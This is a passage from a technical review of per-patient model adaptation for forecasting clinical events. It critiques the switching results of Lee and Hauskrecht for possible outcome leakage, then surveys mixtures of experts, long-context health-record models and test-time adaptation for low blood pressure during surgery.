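The 2021 paper describes adaptation as clearly better at all time steps, but it should make no difference on day 1. The charts cover 19 days, one for each forecast in a 20-day stay, so day 1 should be the first forecast. At that point there are no past forecasts to learn from, so the loss is an empty sum and the self-adapted model is identical to the population model. The paper's wording may be loose, or the charts may number the days differently. More worryingly, the code may have used information that the published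 algorithm doesn't have.

### How many patients were left on day 19?

Both papers include the same chart of how many test patients remained on each day. It shows 1,028 on each of the first four days, then 772, 644 and 516 on the next three, 388 for two days, 260 for three, and 132 on each of the last seven.

Every drop in this series of patient counts is 128 or 256, which real discharges would not produce. The starting number, 1,028, is eight groups of 128 plus four. It is also implausible that no patients left during the first four days, because the study included stays as short as 48 hours.

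The likely explanation is padding in the batches mentioned earlier, which apparently hold 128 patients each. All sequences in a batch must have the same length, so software usually adds empty windows to the shorter stays. A chart that counts the rows in each batch then shows 128 patients until the longest stay in the batch ends. The batches also seem to group stays of similar length, because in a random mix almost every batch would contain a long stay and the count would hardly fall.

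If so, the 132 patients on day 19 could be as few as a handful, and the late-day scores are even less stable than they look. The rise from 1.4 to 52.5 for insulin may also come from a few people who received it day after day, since insulin occurs in 0.36% of windows, or about 30 patient-days even if every patient in the chart is real.

Padding would distort the results more if the empty windows were scored. A self-adapted model would soon learn that one empty window follows another, while the population model might keep predicting blood tests for a patient who had already left. Adaptation would then appear to help most on late days, where most of the padding is. Lee and Hauskrecht don't state whether they excluded these windows. They probably did for the scores by event type, because the 2023 appendix lists a heart rate in 99.5% of windows, which would be impossible if many of them were empty.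 The same check isn't possible for the daily averages, which produced the gains of 11.5 and 8.7 points.

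## Switching between models in intensive care

Self-adaptation makes forecasts of new events worse, and an adapted model can lag behind a sudden change such as sepsis. The population model has learned from many people who went through the same change, so Lee and Hauskrecht run both models and choose between them every night.

### Returning to the population model

The 2021 rule is the discounted form of follow-the-leader that Liu applied to blood tests, but it chooses between only two models. Each night it adds up each model's errors, using the same loss and three-day discount as self-adaptation. The model with the lower total makes the next forecast, and the adapted model is used if the totals are equal.

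Suppose the adapted model has an average loss of 0.10 per event type on each of three quiet days, and the population model has 0.14. On the third night, the discounted totals are 0.16 for the adapted model and 0.22 for the population model, so the rule keeps the adapted model. On the fourth day the patient develops sepsis, and the adapted model's loss is 0.30 while the population model's is 0.20. That night the totals are 0.33 and 0.30, so the rule switches to the population model. Switching can therefore shorten a run of bad forecasts, but it can't prevent the first one. The benefit on later days may also be smaller than one would expect from these numbers, because by then the adapted model has trained on the day of the sepsis too.

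The table shows the 2021 results. The two switching rows differ in whether the adapted model updates all its parameters or only its output layer.

| AUPRC | All events | New events | Repeated events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 29.61 | 15.85 | 52.04 |
| Self-adapted, all parameters | 41.13 | 11.11 | 52.83 |
| Switching, all parameters | 42.14 | 15.55 | 53.73 |
| Switching, output layer only | 42.62 | 14.37 | 53.91 |

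Switching adds about 1 point to the total score with full adaptation and 1.7 points with output-layer adaptation, which scored 40.89 without it. The effect is larger on new events, where switching recovers 94% of what full adaptation had lost. Lee and Hauskrecht attribute this to the rule correctly choosing the population model for these events. But the rule picks one model for the whole night, so it can't use the population model for a first dialysis and the adapted model for a tenth dose of antibiotic.

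The recovery may instead come from timing. Early in a stay, most event types are still new to the patient, and the paper reports that the rule mostly chose the population model in the early days and the adapted model later. If so, a much simpler rule, such as using the population model for the first few days of every stay, might do as well, but the paper doesn't test one.

### Learning from similar days in other stays

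A patient's own past can't show what follows a complication she has never had, but other patients' records can. The subpopulation model that Lee and Hauskrecht added in 2023 uses those records in four steps:

1. Run the trained population model over every training stay. For each day, store the hidden state together with the events of the following day.
2. On the night of the forecast, calculate the current patient's hidden state and find the k stored states closest to it.
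3. Copy the population model and train the copy's output layer on what happened after those k days, with the same stopping rule as in self-adaptation.
4. Use the copy to forecast tomorrow.

The system doesn't need to store anything else about past stays, because the output layer takes only the hidden state as input. For the pneumonia patient on Wednesday night, the nearest states might come from other patients who had just been put on a ventilator and started on insulin. Some of them will have needed dialysis the next day, a possibility the model could not learn from her own three days of data.

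Used alone, this subpopulation model scores 33.84, compared with 37.54 for the population model. Lee and Hauskrecht say it does poorly because the copy learns from similar patients and never from the current patient. That explains why it does worse than self-adaptation, but not why it does worse than no adaptation.

A more likely reason is that the neighbours contain little new information. They come from the training set, so the population model has already learned from them and uses the hidden state to distinguish their situation from others. Further training on a few of them mainly adds chance variation. If an event follows 2% of days like this one, there is a 36% chance that none of 50 neighbours had it, and training on those 50 would wrongly lower the forecast. The output layer also has 145,179 parameters that can fit this chance variation. The settings listed in the paper don't include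 the number of neighbours, k, so it isn't clear how severe this problem was.

Data from similar patients can still help when a predictor means different things in different groups. *Development and Validation of a Personalized Model With Transfer Learning* describes an example in forecasting acute kidney injury. The 20 most important predictors in its global model were less informative in most high-risk subgroups than in the whole population. With those predictors, the global model had an AUROC of 0.61 across the subgroups, and the personalised model had 0.65.

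### Training on both

The combined model trains on the patient's own past and on the neighbours at the same time. It minimises

L_C = L_I + µ · L_S,

where L_I is the discounted loss on the patient's own days, L_S is the loss on the neighbours' days and µ sets the balance between them. The paper doesn't report µ either, although the result could depend on it heavily. With a bandwidth of three days, the weights on the patient's own days never add up to more than 2.53. If k were 100 and µ were 1, the neighbours would have about 40 times as much weight as the patient.

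| AUPRC, 2023 | All events | New events | Repeated events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 37.54 | 16.29 | 48.19 |
| Subpopulation model | 33.84 | 14.03 | 46.69 |
| Self-adapted model | 46.25 | 13.00 | 48.17 |
| Combined model | 47.08 | 14.63 | 48.07 |
| Switching | 49.28 | 16.30 | 51.01 |
| Per-event switching | 64.78 | 42.93 | 69.12 |

The combined model scores 0.8 points higher than self-adaptation, a small difference for a single split of the data. The change on new events is more interesting, because the combined model recovers half of what self-adaptation lost and also does better than the subpopulation model.

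So a poor model can still provide useful training data. Some of the neighbours had the events that are new to this patient, and training on them brings the forecasts for those events back up. The neighbours also make it harder for the copy to overfit to the patient's own three days. Days chosen at random might do that just as well, but the paper doesn't compare the two.

### Choosing among four models

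The 2023 version of the switching rule selects among four models: population, subpopulation, self-adapted and combined. It again uses the one with the lowest discounted loss, averaged over all event types.

On the first day, the rule chose the population model for 28% of patients and the subpopulation model for 14%. Both shares then dropped sharply. The combined model was the most common choice from day 2 to day 15, and the self-adapted model's share rose quickly from day 16. Lee and Hauskrecht suggest that by then a patient's own history is long enough to make the neighbours unnecessary. This is plausible, but very few patients may have remained by then.

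Switching scores 49.28, 2.2 points more than the combined model. On new events it scores 16.30, almost the same as the population model. Timing explains the score on new events less well than it did in 2021, because the rule rarely used the population model after the first day. For most of the stay it used the combined model, which scores only 14.63 on new events.

### A separate choice for every event type

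Per-event switching makes the same comparison separately for each event type. On one night, it could use the self-adapted model for antibiotics, the population model for dialysis and the combined model for X-rays. This extension is sensible because self-adaptation improves forecasts of repeated drugs but worsens forecasts of one-off procedures. Per-event switching has a total score of 64.78, 15.5 points above ordinary switching, and its score on new events rises from 16.30 to 42.93.

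The score on new events is very hard to explain. If a patient has never had dialysis, the only evidence for choosing a dialysis model comes from days without dialysis. On each of those days, a model that forecast dialysis with probability p has a loss of −ln(1 − p), so the rule favors the model with the lowest forecasts. That choice doesn't help identify which patients will need dialysis tomorrow. One would therefore expect a score near those of the four candidates, which range from 13.00 to 16.29.

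The jump also can't come from ranking patients who have already had an event above those who haven't, because the new-event score leaves out repeated events.

The column headings in the appendix must be shifted by one to match the event frequencies, which leaves no column of scores for per-event switching. Those scores can be calculated from the final column, which gives the percentage gain over the population model. For interventional radiology (procedures guided by imaging), the population model scores 1.40 and the gain is 835.6%, so per-event switching must have scored 1.40 × 9.356 = 13.1.

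| AUPRC | Population | Subpopulation | Self-adapted | Combined | Switching | Per-event switching (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional radiology | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 13.1 |
| Thyroid hormone test (TSH) | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 15.7 |
| Intubation | 8.1 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 24.4 |
| Extubation | 19.6 | 16.4 | 7.8 | 13.4 | 13.2 | 43.5 |
| Chest X-ray | 45.4 | 37.7 | 41.9 | 41.7 | 43.4 | 74.8 |
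| Lactate test | 63.7 | 56.4 | 57.7 | 60.7 | 63.4 | 84.8 |
| Insulin | 1.4 | 0.7 | 52.5 | 60.8 | 51.8 | 82.7 |

A switching method can beat every model in its pool if different models predict well for different patients. But interventional radiology occurs in about 1% of windows, so random guessing would score about 1, and none of the four models does much better. Choosing among four nearly useless forecasts shouldn't give a score of 13 unless the choice itself contains information about the next day.

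### An index that includes tomorrow

The published switching algorithm may show where that information came from. On night t, the system forecasts tomorrow's events, yₜ₊₁. The self-adaptation algorithm sums past errors from i = 1 to t − 1, so the last outcome it uses is yₜ, today's events. The switching algorithm sums errors from i = 1 to t, so its last term is e(yₜ₊₁, ŷₜ₊₁), the error of the forecast the system is about to make. That error can't be calculated until tomorrow's events are known.

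Both papers print the sum this way. The inputs listed above it stop at yₜ, and the 2023 text describes the per-event version as using "each model's performance at the previous time step". So the upper limit could be a misprint that the second paper copied from the first. But if the code used the same limit, it used the outcome to choose the forecast, an error known as leakage.

Leakage would have a large effect because the term for the coming day has a weight of 1, more than any past day. In the sepsis example, on the night before the patient falls ill, including the coming day gives totals of 0.46 for the adapted model and 0.42 for the population model. The rule would then switch to the population model just in time, which a rule that used only past days could not do.

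With per-event switching, leakage can produce good scores from worthless models. Suppose one model gives every patient a 2% chance of dialysis tomorrow and another gives everyone 1%, so neither can rank patients. For a patient who has never had dialysis, each past day favours the 1% model by 0.010, for a total of at most 0.026 after discounting. If she gets dialysis tomorrow, that outcome favours the 2% model by 0.69, so if it leaks into the choice of model, she gets the higher prediction.

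A rule that includes tomorrow's outcome therefore selects 2% for everyone who will get dialysis and 1% for everyone who won't, which ranks the patients perfectly and gives an AUPRC of 100. A rule without that outcome selects 1% for all of them and does no better than chance. Real forecasts vary between patients as well as between models, so leakage would usually raise a score without making it perfect.

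Leakage would also explain why ordinary switching gains much less. One choice among four models can pass on at most 2 bits about tomorrow, while separate choices for all 283 event types can pass on up to 566. The single choice also depends on the average loss over all event types, to which a rare event contributes little. Lee and Hauskrecht note that the largest percentage gains are for infrequent events, and present this as an advantage where data are scarce. Leakage would produce the same pattern, since rare events have the lowest scores to begin with.

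The first-day choices support the same conclusion. Before the first forecast there are no past errors, so all four models have a loss of zero. A fixed tie-breaking rule would choose the same model for every patient, and a random one would choose each model for about a quarter of patients. The reported shares of 28% and 14% fit neither rule. This objection doesn't apply if "day 1" in the chart is the second forecast, but a 20-day stay has 19 forecasts and the chart has 19 days, which suggests that day 1 is the first.

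The published rule has another problem, even with the sum stopped at t − 1. It appears to score past days with tonight's self-adapted model, which has just trained on those same days. That training started from the population model and lowered exactly this loss, so the self-adapted model should win nearly every comparison. Yet the combined model usually won for two weeks, so the code must not have followed this reading of the rule. It may have compared the forecasts each model made at the time, which would be fair, or it may have included tomorrow's outcome.

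The public documentation doesn't settle the question. The instructions for the 2021 paper's code, in the repository *neural online adaptive learning*, list an option that turns switching on but don't specify which days it counts. They mention neither per-event switching nor the retrieval of similar days. The abstract of Lee's (2022) doctoral thesis on the same methods, *Neural Event Prediction for Clinical Event Time-Series*, describes switching only as selecting the model with the best chance of a good prediction.

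The commands in the repository's instructions set the learning rate for adaptation to 0.0005, a tenth of the 0.005 in the paper. With the smaller rate, the first gradient step in the earlier example would shift an event's log-odds by about 0.08 instead of 0.77. The published results could therefore come from much weaker adaptation than the paper describes, although its strength also depends on the number of steps.

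The repository includes the trained models and the data preparation code, so anyone with access to MIMIC-III could rerun the 2021 switching experiment with the sum stopped at t − 1. Another test would be to shuffle the next day's outcomes among the patients. A forecast made without using those outcomes would then score no better than chance, but one that used them would still score well because its choice of model would depend on the shuffled outcomes.

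Leakage is the most likely explanation for the per-event results, given the scores for interventional radiology and for new events in general, so the 64.78 should not count as evidence that per-event switching works. Ordinary switching is harder to judge because its gains of 1 to 2 points are believable without leakage but come from the same printed rule. Leakage in that rule would not affect the scores of the self-adapted and combined models, because neither model uses the rule.

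### How often to update, and at what cost

One of the two obstacles Lee and Hauskrecht name to using the system in a hospital is deciding how often to update it. Updates too close together may make the parameters unstable, and updates too far apart may miss changes in the patient. Lee and Hauskrecht recommend research on when to update a model and when to store and reuse an earlier one.

Restarting from the population model each night keeps instability from building up over a stay, but the forecasts can still jump, especially when the system switches models. A patient's predicted chance of needing insulin could rise from 10% to 50% overnight because the system switched models, even though the patient's condition had not changed. Staff would need a way to tell such a jump from a real deterioration.

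The other obstacle is computing capacity, since the system has to maintain individual models for thousands of patients. This looks manageable if the system updates only the output layer, once a day. One adapted layer takes about 0.6 megabytes, so three versions for each of 1,000 patients would need less than 2 gigabytes. Finding similar days also takes little computation. If each of the roughly 4,100 training patients supplies five days, the search compares the current hidden state with about 20,000 stored ones.

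Hourly windows would let the system respond to sepsis sooner, but they would require 24 times as many updates. Each window would also contain far fewer events, and a bandwidth of three windows would cover three hours instead of three days. A hospital would have to retune the discount and update size on data from past patients.

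## Personal prediction without changing the model's parameters

A hospital that updates a network for every patient has to maintain thousands of models and explain their sudden jumps. It could instead use one model with fixed parameters that makes better use of each patient's history. Researchers have tried this by adding specialised networks for different groups of patients, giving the model its own past errors as inputs, and training on far more patients with far longer records.

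### A mixture of experts

In 2022, Lee and Hauskrecht added a residual mixture of experts to their population model and tested it on the same patients and 348 event types as the 2021 self-adapted model. They first train the population model, which has a hidden state of 512 numbers, and freeze it. They then train a set of smaller recurrent networks, the experts, to correct its forecasts. Another network, the gate, uses the patient's history to give each expert a weight. The weights add up to 1 and can change from day to day.

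Suppose the frozen network gives insulin tomorrow a score of −2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12. One expert's correction is +1.5, another's is −0.5, and the gate weights them 0.8 and 0.2. The combined correction is 1.1, so the score rises to −0.9 and the probability to 0.29. For a patient with a different history, the gate might reverse the weights using the same parameters, and the probability would fall from 0.12 to 0.11.

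The published equation instead applies the sigmoid to each expert's output before adding it to the base forecast, so a correction could never be negative and a total could exceed 1. This is probably a slip in the notation. Training penalises large parameters in the experts at least 75,000 times as strongly as in the base network, yet under the published equation an expert whose parameters were all zero would add 0.5 to every forecast. If the scores are added before the sigmoid is applied, as in the example, the penalty makes sense because it keeps the corrections small.

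The base network alone has an AUPRC of 30.44. The table compares the residual mixture with a plain mixture, which has experts and a gate but no base network.

| Number of experts | Residual mixture | Plain mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.36 | 28.51 |
| 5 | 31.30 | 28.01 |
| 10 | 31.49 | 28.43 |
| 20 | 31.57 | 29.53 |
| 50 | 31.69 | 30.08 |
| 100 | 31.69 | 30.85 |

The best residual mixture gains 1.25 points. Five experts achieve about 70% of that gain, but a single expert doesn't help. Expert size hardly matters, since 50 experts score between 31.64 and 31.69 whether each has 8 hidden units or 256. The plain mixture beats the base network only with 100 experts, but that comparison is a little unfair because each expert has 64 hidden units and the base network has 512.

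The mixture's gain of 1.25 points is about a tenth of the 11.5 points that the same researchers reported for online adaptation, but most of the difference probably comes from the scoring. The self-adapted model's gain in 2023 was only about 1.4 points when averaged over event types, as the mixture's results are. The two approaches may therefore be about equally good overall, though the event lists differ and the 2022 paper's baselines don't include the adapted model.

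However, they help with very different events. Each cell in the next table gives the population model's AUPRC, followed by that of the mixture or the self-adapted model.

| Event type | Residual mixture (2022) | Self-adapted model (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 0.8 → 0.8 | 1.4 → 52.5 |
| Ampicillin | 27.5 → 29.8 | 21.2 → 60.5 |
| Acyclovir | 62.2 → 65.0 | 63.3 → 76.5 |
| Haemodialysis | 32.2 → 37.8 | 33.3 → 42.5 |
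| Lactate test | 49.8 → 55.7 | 63.7 → 57.7 |
| Chest tube removal | 18.3 → 18.4 | 21.2 → 6.3 |
| Extubation | 19.9 → 19.9 | 19.6 → 7.8 |
| Intubation | 7.5 → 7.5 | 8.1 → 4.3 |

The mixture doesn't worsen forecasts of one-off procedures, presumably because its experts learned from thousands of stays what tends to follow an intubation. But it misses nearly all of the improvement that adaptation brings for drugs given day after day, most clearly insulin. If the patients who received insulin did so for days on end, as the adapted model's score suggests, then predicting that a patient who had it today will have it tomorrow would have worked well. Neither the base network nor the mixture learned that rule for such a rare event, although their input includes today's insulin. So there is room for a better fixed model here, even a simple one.

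An expert also describes a group of patients and has no term for the individual. Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Effects Mixture of Experts*, add one for continuous measurements:

y = x · βₖ + z · uᵢ + ε

Here βₖ belongs to expert k, and uᵢ is a personal deviation that is the same for every expert. The lung model similarly combines subtype and individual terms, but in this model a gate assigns each measurement to an expert, so a patient can move between groups. For a new patient, uᵢ is unknown, so the range of likely values is wider.

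### Giving the network its own errors

*Self-Correcting Recurrent Neural Network for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction in Critical Care* (Du, Pan and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that receives its past forecasts together with their outcomes. Every hour, it forecasts whether an intensive-care patient will have acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, over the next six hours. The injury is defined as passing less than 0.5 mL of urine per kilogram of body weight per hour for at least six hours, so the outcome of each forecast is known six hours later. At 6 pm, for example, the network uses its noon forecast and the actual outcome to update its hidden state. For the first six hours of a stay, before any outcome is known, it uses a default value learned in training instead.

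With this design, the network learns from thousands of patient stays how much to adjust its next forecast after an error. This is an advantage over taking gradient steps on one patient's data, where the size of the adjustment depends on a learning rate chosen in advance.

Each forecast also becomes an input six hours later, so training could distort the noon forecast to make it more useful at 6 pm. Du and colleagues prevent this by blocking the training signal from later forecasts back to earlier ones. Without the block, the AUROC of their best model on MIMIC-III drops from 0.893 to 0.852. That model also predicts the next hour's measurements, so it gets some feedback after one hour as well as after six.

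The network was tested by cross-validation on about 25,000 patients from MIMIC-III and 11,000 from eICU, a database covering many American intensive care units.

| AUROC | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary recurrent network | 0.779 | 0.825 |
| Self-correcting network | 0.889 | 0.837 |
| Self-correcting network that also predicts measurements | 0.893 | 0.871 |

The gain on MIMIC-III is large, but error correction may not be the cause. The outcome tells the network whether the patient has had kidney injury over the past six hours, while the noon forecast adds no information because the network computed it from inputs it had already received. Recent kidney injury was hard to infer from the ordinary networks' inputs, which included urine output but apparently not body weight, apart from a flag for obesity. An output of 40 mL an hour is above the threshold for a 60 kg patient but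 below it for a 100 kg patient.

A patient with kidney injury now will often still have it in six hours, so knowing the current state helps a lot. Du and colleagues don't report a persistence baseline or describe removing hours when the patient already has the injury. A fairer comparison would give an ordinary network the past outcomes without the past forecasts. If that network's AUROC also rose to about 0.89, the self-correction would have contributed nothing.

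In Lee and Hauskrecht's task, the network already gets this feedback. Wednesday night's forecast predicts Thursday's events, and those events are part of the input on Thursday night. Adding the past forecasts would therefore probably help less there than for MIMIC-III's kidney patients.

### Longer histories

A longer record can identify a patient's type before the current stay begins. In the earlier example with 1% of patients in type A, the ideal forecast of another lactate test rose from 0.31 to 0.83 over six repeats in a row. If the six repeats happened during an earlier admission, and the patient's type hasn't changed, a model with access to that record can forecast 0.83 from the start of the new stay.

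Most models of health records can't use events from that far back. They process a record as tokens, codes that each stand for an event or part of one, and many have a context window (the number of tokens they can use at once) of only 512. The computation a transformer needs grows with the square of the sequence's length. In *Context Clues*, Wornow, Bedi and colleagues (2024) studied how much a longer window helps. They trained 16 models, using four architectures, on the records of 2.5 million patients from one academic medical centre, with an average of 1,364 events per patient. Two of the architectures, Mamba and Hyena, need less computation than a transformer on long sequences.

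The researchers froze the models and used their summaries of each patient to predict 14 outcomes, such as a long hospital stay, an abnormal blood test or a new diagnosis within a year. Mamba with a window of 16,000 tokens had the best average AUROC, 0.807, compared with 0.777 for the previous best model, which had a window of 512 tokens. Some of that gain may come from the different architecture rather than the longer window. Hyena became much worse beyond 4,000 tokens, so a longer window doesn't help every design.

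Long records are also often repetitive. Staff often enter the same chronic diagnosis at every visit, partly for billing, and these repeated entries fill the context window but add little information. Wornow and colleagues divided the patients into four equal groups by how repetitive their records were. The table gives Mamba's Brier score for each group, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (lower is better).

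| Patient's record | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Least repetitive quarter | 0.0644 | 0.0605 |
| Second quarter | 0.0737 | 0.0670 |
| Third quarter | 0.0744 | 0.0700 |
| Most repetitive quarter | 0.0790 | 0.0746 |

The longer window cuts the error by 6% to 9% in every group but doesn't narrow the gap between groups, although Wornow and colleagues describe the long-context models as more robust to repetition. With either window, the score is about 23% worse for the most repetitive records than for the least repetitive ones. Records with very irregular times between events also score worse, and the longer window again helps every group without closing the gap.

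Repetition may not be the whole cause. Even a perfectly calibrated model has a higher Brier score when the outcome is more common. Its score is 0.048 if every patient has a 5% risk and 0.090 if every patient has a 10% risk. Patients with long, repetitive records are probably sicker, so some of the gap would exist even if repetition had no effect.

Later entries in a record were harder to predict than earlier ones, which fits less well with the idea of inferring a patient's type. In ordinary text, later words are easier to predict because they have more context before them. Wornow and colleagues suggest that disease becomes more varied as people age, and that old diagnoses then become less useful for predicting new ones. More history still helped, but not enough to offset whatever made the later entries harder. Mamba predicted better with longer context windows throughout the record, and the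 advantage grew towards the end.

A longer history also gives a model more information about how staff keep records. *Medical world models* (2026), a review, cautions that the future in these records is "not purely biological". For example, a model may correctly predict that a diagnosis will be copied into the record again, but that prediction reflects billing practice and is of little use to the patient.

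### Many more patients

Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, has trained the largest models of this kind. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers with up to 1 billion parameters and a window of 8,192 tokens, trained on the records of 118 million patients. Like TWICE, the models predict by simulating possible futures.

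Datasets this large help with rare types of patient because a fixed model can learn how such patients behave only if it has examples of them. If a type occurs once in 100,000 patients, 118 million records contain about 1,180 examples, while the 4,100 training patients in Lee and Hauskrecht's study would probably contain none. But more training data can't help a model recognize a rare type sooner from an ambiguous history. In the lactate example, the ideal forecast after three repeats is 0.43 no matter how many patients the model has learned from.

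Waxler and colleagues also compared the models with a baseline that simply repeats the patient's past events, a check missing from the adaptation papers. The task was to predict everything that would happen during a single visit, and the models beat the baseline for office visits, emergency visits and hospital admissions. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a newer Epic model. For infants admitted to hospital, the model had an AUPRC of 59.4 for ordered medications and 75.3 for numeric laboratory tests, while repeating past events scored at most 30.2 and 37.2 across eight lookback periods. This baseline is easier to beat than copying yesterday's events in intensive care, since treatment changes more between visits than from one day to the next.

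New diseases were harder to predict than flare-ups of known ones. Waxler and colleagues compared their largest model with models trained specifically for each task. The largest model had the higher AUROC for four of five flare-ups, such as asthma attacks in people with asthma, but for only one of six first-time diseases. It had the higher AUPRC for all six of those diseases. Self-adaptation has a similar weakness with new events, though the simulation method may partly explain it.

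Fewer than 1.5% of patients developed each of the new diseases within two years, and the researchers simulated 60 futures per patient. The smallest forecast above zero is therefore 1 in 60, or 1.7%, which is higher than the average risk. A patient with a true risk of 1% has a 55% chance of getting a forecast of exactly zero, and even a patient with a risk of 4% has a 9% chance, so the ranking of patients depends heavily on luck. Waxler and colleagues found that these tasks were particularly sensitive to the number of simulations and suggest running more of them.

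The newer model has 4.3 billion parameters and a window of 16,384 tokens. AUROC for readmission within 30 days rose from 0.772 with the old model to 0.799 with the new one, but for first-time diseases the changes ranged from a loss of 1.7% to a gain of 1.9%. The largest improvement was in predicting laboratory values after a change of treatment, where errors fell by 18% to 46%. The old model sorted each result into one of ten groups, so a mildly raised value and a critical one could fall in the same group. The new model uses 30 groups, with finer divisions at the extremes, and also receives vital signs and drug doses. Nagarathnam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of size.

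The average patient in their data has only 1,685 tokens, so even the older window would hold a typical record several times over. The longer window mainly benefits people who have had a great deal of care. The evaluation is weakest for these patients because the researchers discard simulations that run out of tokens before the end of the forecast period, which happens more often with dense records. They also say that their results don't establish whether the forecasts are calibrated risks for individuals, and that hospitals need to validate the model locally.

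### Rare events

Rare events are a separate problem from rare patients. In the data behind *EHRAdapt*, which come from about 4 million people, the most common event type appears 87.6 million times and the median one about 20 times. A network can't learn much about an event from 20 examples. *EHRAdapt* therefore starts from the event's name, which a language model trained on medical terminology converts into a list of numbers. A rare infection gets a list similar to those of better-known infections, and training then adds a correction specific to that event.

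This is partial pooling again, applied to events instead of patients. Removing the information from the names hurt predictions most for rare events. Removing the event-specific corrections made predictions worse overall but better for the rarest 30% of event types, whose corrections had apparently fitted noise.

The benefit extended to diagnosing rare infections. The full model had an AUPRC of 23.3 to 24.7 on six groups of rare diseases, depending on the underlying language model, compared with 19.0 for a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that used counts of past events. A language model with 7 billion parameters did no better than those with 1 billion. The disease tests also used only two months of history, so the gain required neither a large model nor a long record.

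This suggests a way to improve forecasts of new events for a patient in intensive care. If she has never had a drug and few other patients have either, a model that has related it to similar drugs can still use what it has learned about those drugs.

### What an update could still add

None of these studies compares its model with one that updates its parameters for each patient, so they do not show whether a better shared model would make such updates unnecessary.

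A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle whether nightly updates add anything that a longer window would not. Researchers could take one pretrained model, give it a short or a long window of the patient's record, and run each version with and without nightly updates to its output layer. If updating stopped helping with the long window, the updates had only been recovering information already in the record. If it still helped, that would point to something the shared model had never learned.

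The best argument for a fixed model is that a hospital can validate it once on past patients, and the next patient gets exactly the parameters that passed the test. A hospital can also replay an updating procedure on past patients, but it has to test the learning rate, the stopping rule and every length of stay as well as the starting model. Even with a fixed model, a good result in one hospital may not hold in another.

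The case for updating is strongest when a patient is unlike anyone in the training data. For example, the model trained only on types A and B can never give a repeat test a probability below 0.3. If a woman's true rate is 0.05, the model's expected log loss can't fall below 0.40. After ten tests without a repeat, the coin formula would estimate her rate at 0.08 and reduce the expected loss to 0.21, close to the minimum of 0.20.

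Ten tests are also enough to make the update reasonably safe, because only 3% of type B patients would go that long without a repeat. But 49% would go two tests without one, and lowering the forecast after two tests would make it worse for all of those patients.

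## Low blood pressure during surgery: adapting a pretrained forecaster

An operating-room monitor can record blood pressure every two seconds, or 450 times in 15 minutes. But most of those readings may come from a stable period and contain little evidence about intraoperative hypotension, the event that staff want to prevent. Hypotension here means a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least one minute. Li and colleagues built CSA-TTA (cross-sample augmented test-time adaptation) to adapt a general-purpose forecaster to each patient during the operation. Because the patient's own readings may include few drops in pressure, CSA-TTA also uses drops from other patients' records.

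### The rare-event problem

Only 12.6% of the samples in the dataset contain hypotension, and for 81.1% of patients, fewer than a fifth of the samples do.

Suppose a shared model keeps forecasting 78 mmHg for a patient whose pressure stays at 84. Adapting to these errors raises the model's forecasts by about 6 mmHg. Later she loses blood and her pressure falls to 60. The shared model would have forecast 63 and triggered an alarm, but the adapted model forecasts 69 and triggers none, because it still applies the correction that was right while her pressure was stable. Self-adaptation made forecasts of new events in intensive care worse for much the same reason.

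### Training without labels

Li and colleagues compare CSA-TTA with two versions of test-time training, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2020. Test-time training updates a model on each new input without needing the correct answer. The model has an encoder that summarises the input, a main head that turns the summary into a forecast, and an auxiliary head that uses the same summary for a task that needs no label. Developers train all three parts together. After deployment, the method takes a few gradient steps to lower the auxiliary loss on each new input, typically changing only the encoder. The main head then forecasts from the new summary.

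A common auxiliary task is masked reconstruction, in which the system hides some of the input values and the model estimates them from the rest. The loss is

L = (1/|M|) · Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)², summed over the hidden values j in M,

where xⱼ is the true value and x̂ⱼ the estimate. The monitor has already recorded the hidden values, so nobody has to label anything. The model might have to estimate a patient's heart rate from her blood pressure and temperature, for example, and in doing so adjust to how they are related in her. But a better estimate of her temperature need not improve the forecast of her blood pressure. The update helps only if both tasks depend on the same features of the input.

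Forecasting also offers a more direct training signal, because the right answer arrives after a delay. At 10:30, a forecast made at 10:15 can be checked against the readings taken since. CSA-TTA trains on such past forecasts, as Lee and Hauskrecht's nightly updates do. But the model could instead take the same readings as input. *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two uses on several data sets and found that training on newly revealed values was not consistently better than using them as input.

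CSA-TTA's forecaster takes only the last 15 minutes as input, while its updates can also use older readings. An unadapted model with a longer input might gain as much, but Li and colleagues don't test one.

### Borrowing drops from other patients

CSA-TTA works in five steps:

1. Cut the training patients' records into segments, each with an input and the readings that followed it. Put segments with hypotension in one half of the bank and segments without it in the other.
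2. Within each half, group the segments by the shape of their curves, using a clustering method called K-Shape.
3. Cut the current patient's recent history into segments of the same length. For each one, find the cluster whose typical curve is most similar, and then the three most similar segments in that cluster. The final comparison uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time so that a two-minute fall can match a three-minute fall.
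4. Mix the retrieved segments in a fixed ratio, for example three with hypotension to four without, and vary them slightly, for instance by adding noise.
5. Train the model on these segments and the patient's own history, then make the forecast.

The training loss is the sum of the error on past forecasts and the error on masked reconstruction. If the model was not fine-tuned on surgical data beforehand, CSA-TTA uses only the error on past forecasts. In both cases, it updates only the input layer, the output layer and the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. The experiments use two forecasters, TimesFM and UniTS. The updated layers hold 1.06% of TimesFM's 477 million parameters and 5.44% of UniTS's 1 million.

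According to the paper's main text, step 3 searches only the half of the bank that matches the patient's own segment. For a calm patient, that would retrieve only calm segments and leave the problem unsolved. In the appendix, step 3 searches both halves, which is probably what the system does. It retrieves three segments with hypotension for every four without, so 43% of the retrieved segments contain hypotension, more than three times the share in the data. This offsets the patient's calm history, but it can also push forecasts too low in patients who remain stable.

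### The gain before and after fine-tuning

The main experiment uses VitalDB, a public database of operations at Seoul National University Hospital. Li and colleagues removed operations shorter than an hour and records with many missing or abnormal values, which left 2,150 cases. They used 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, and kept each patient's data in only one group. The training cases also supplied the bank.

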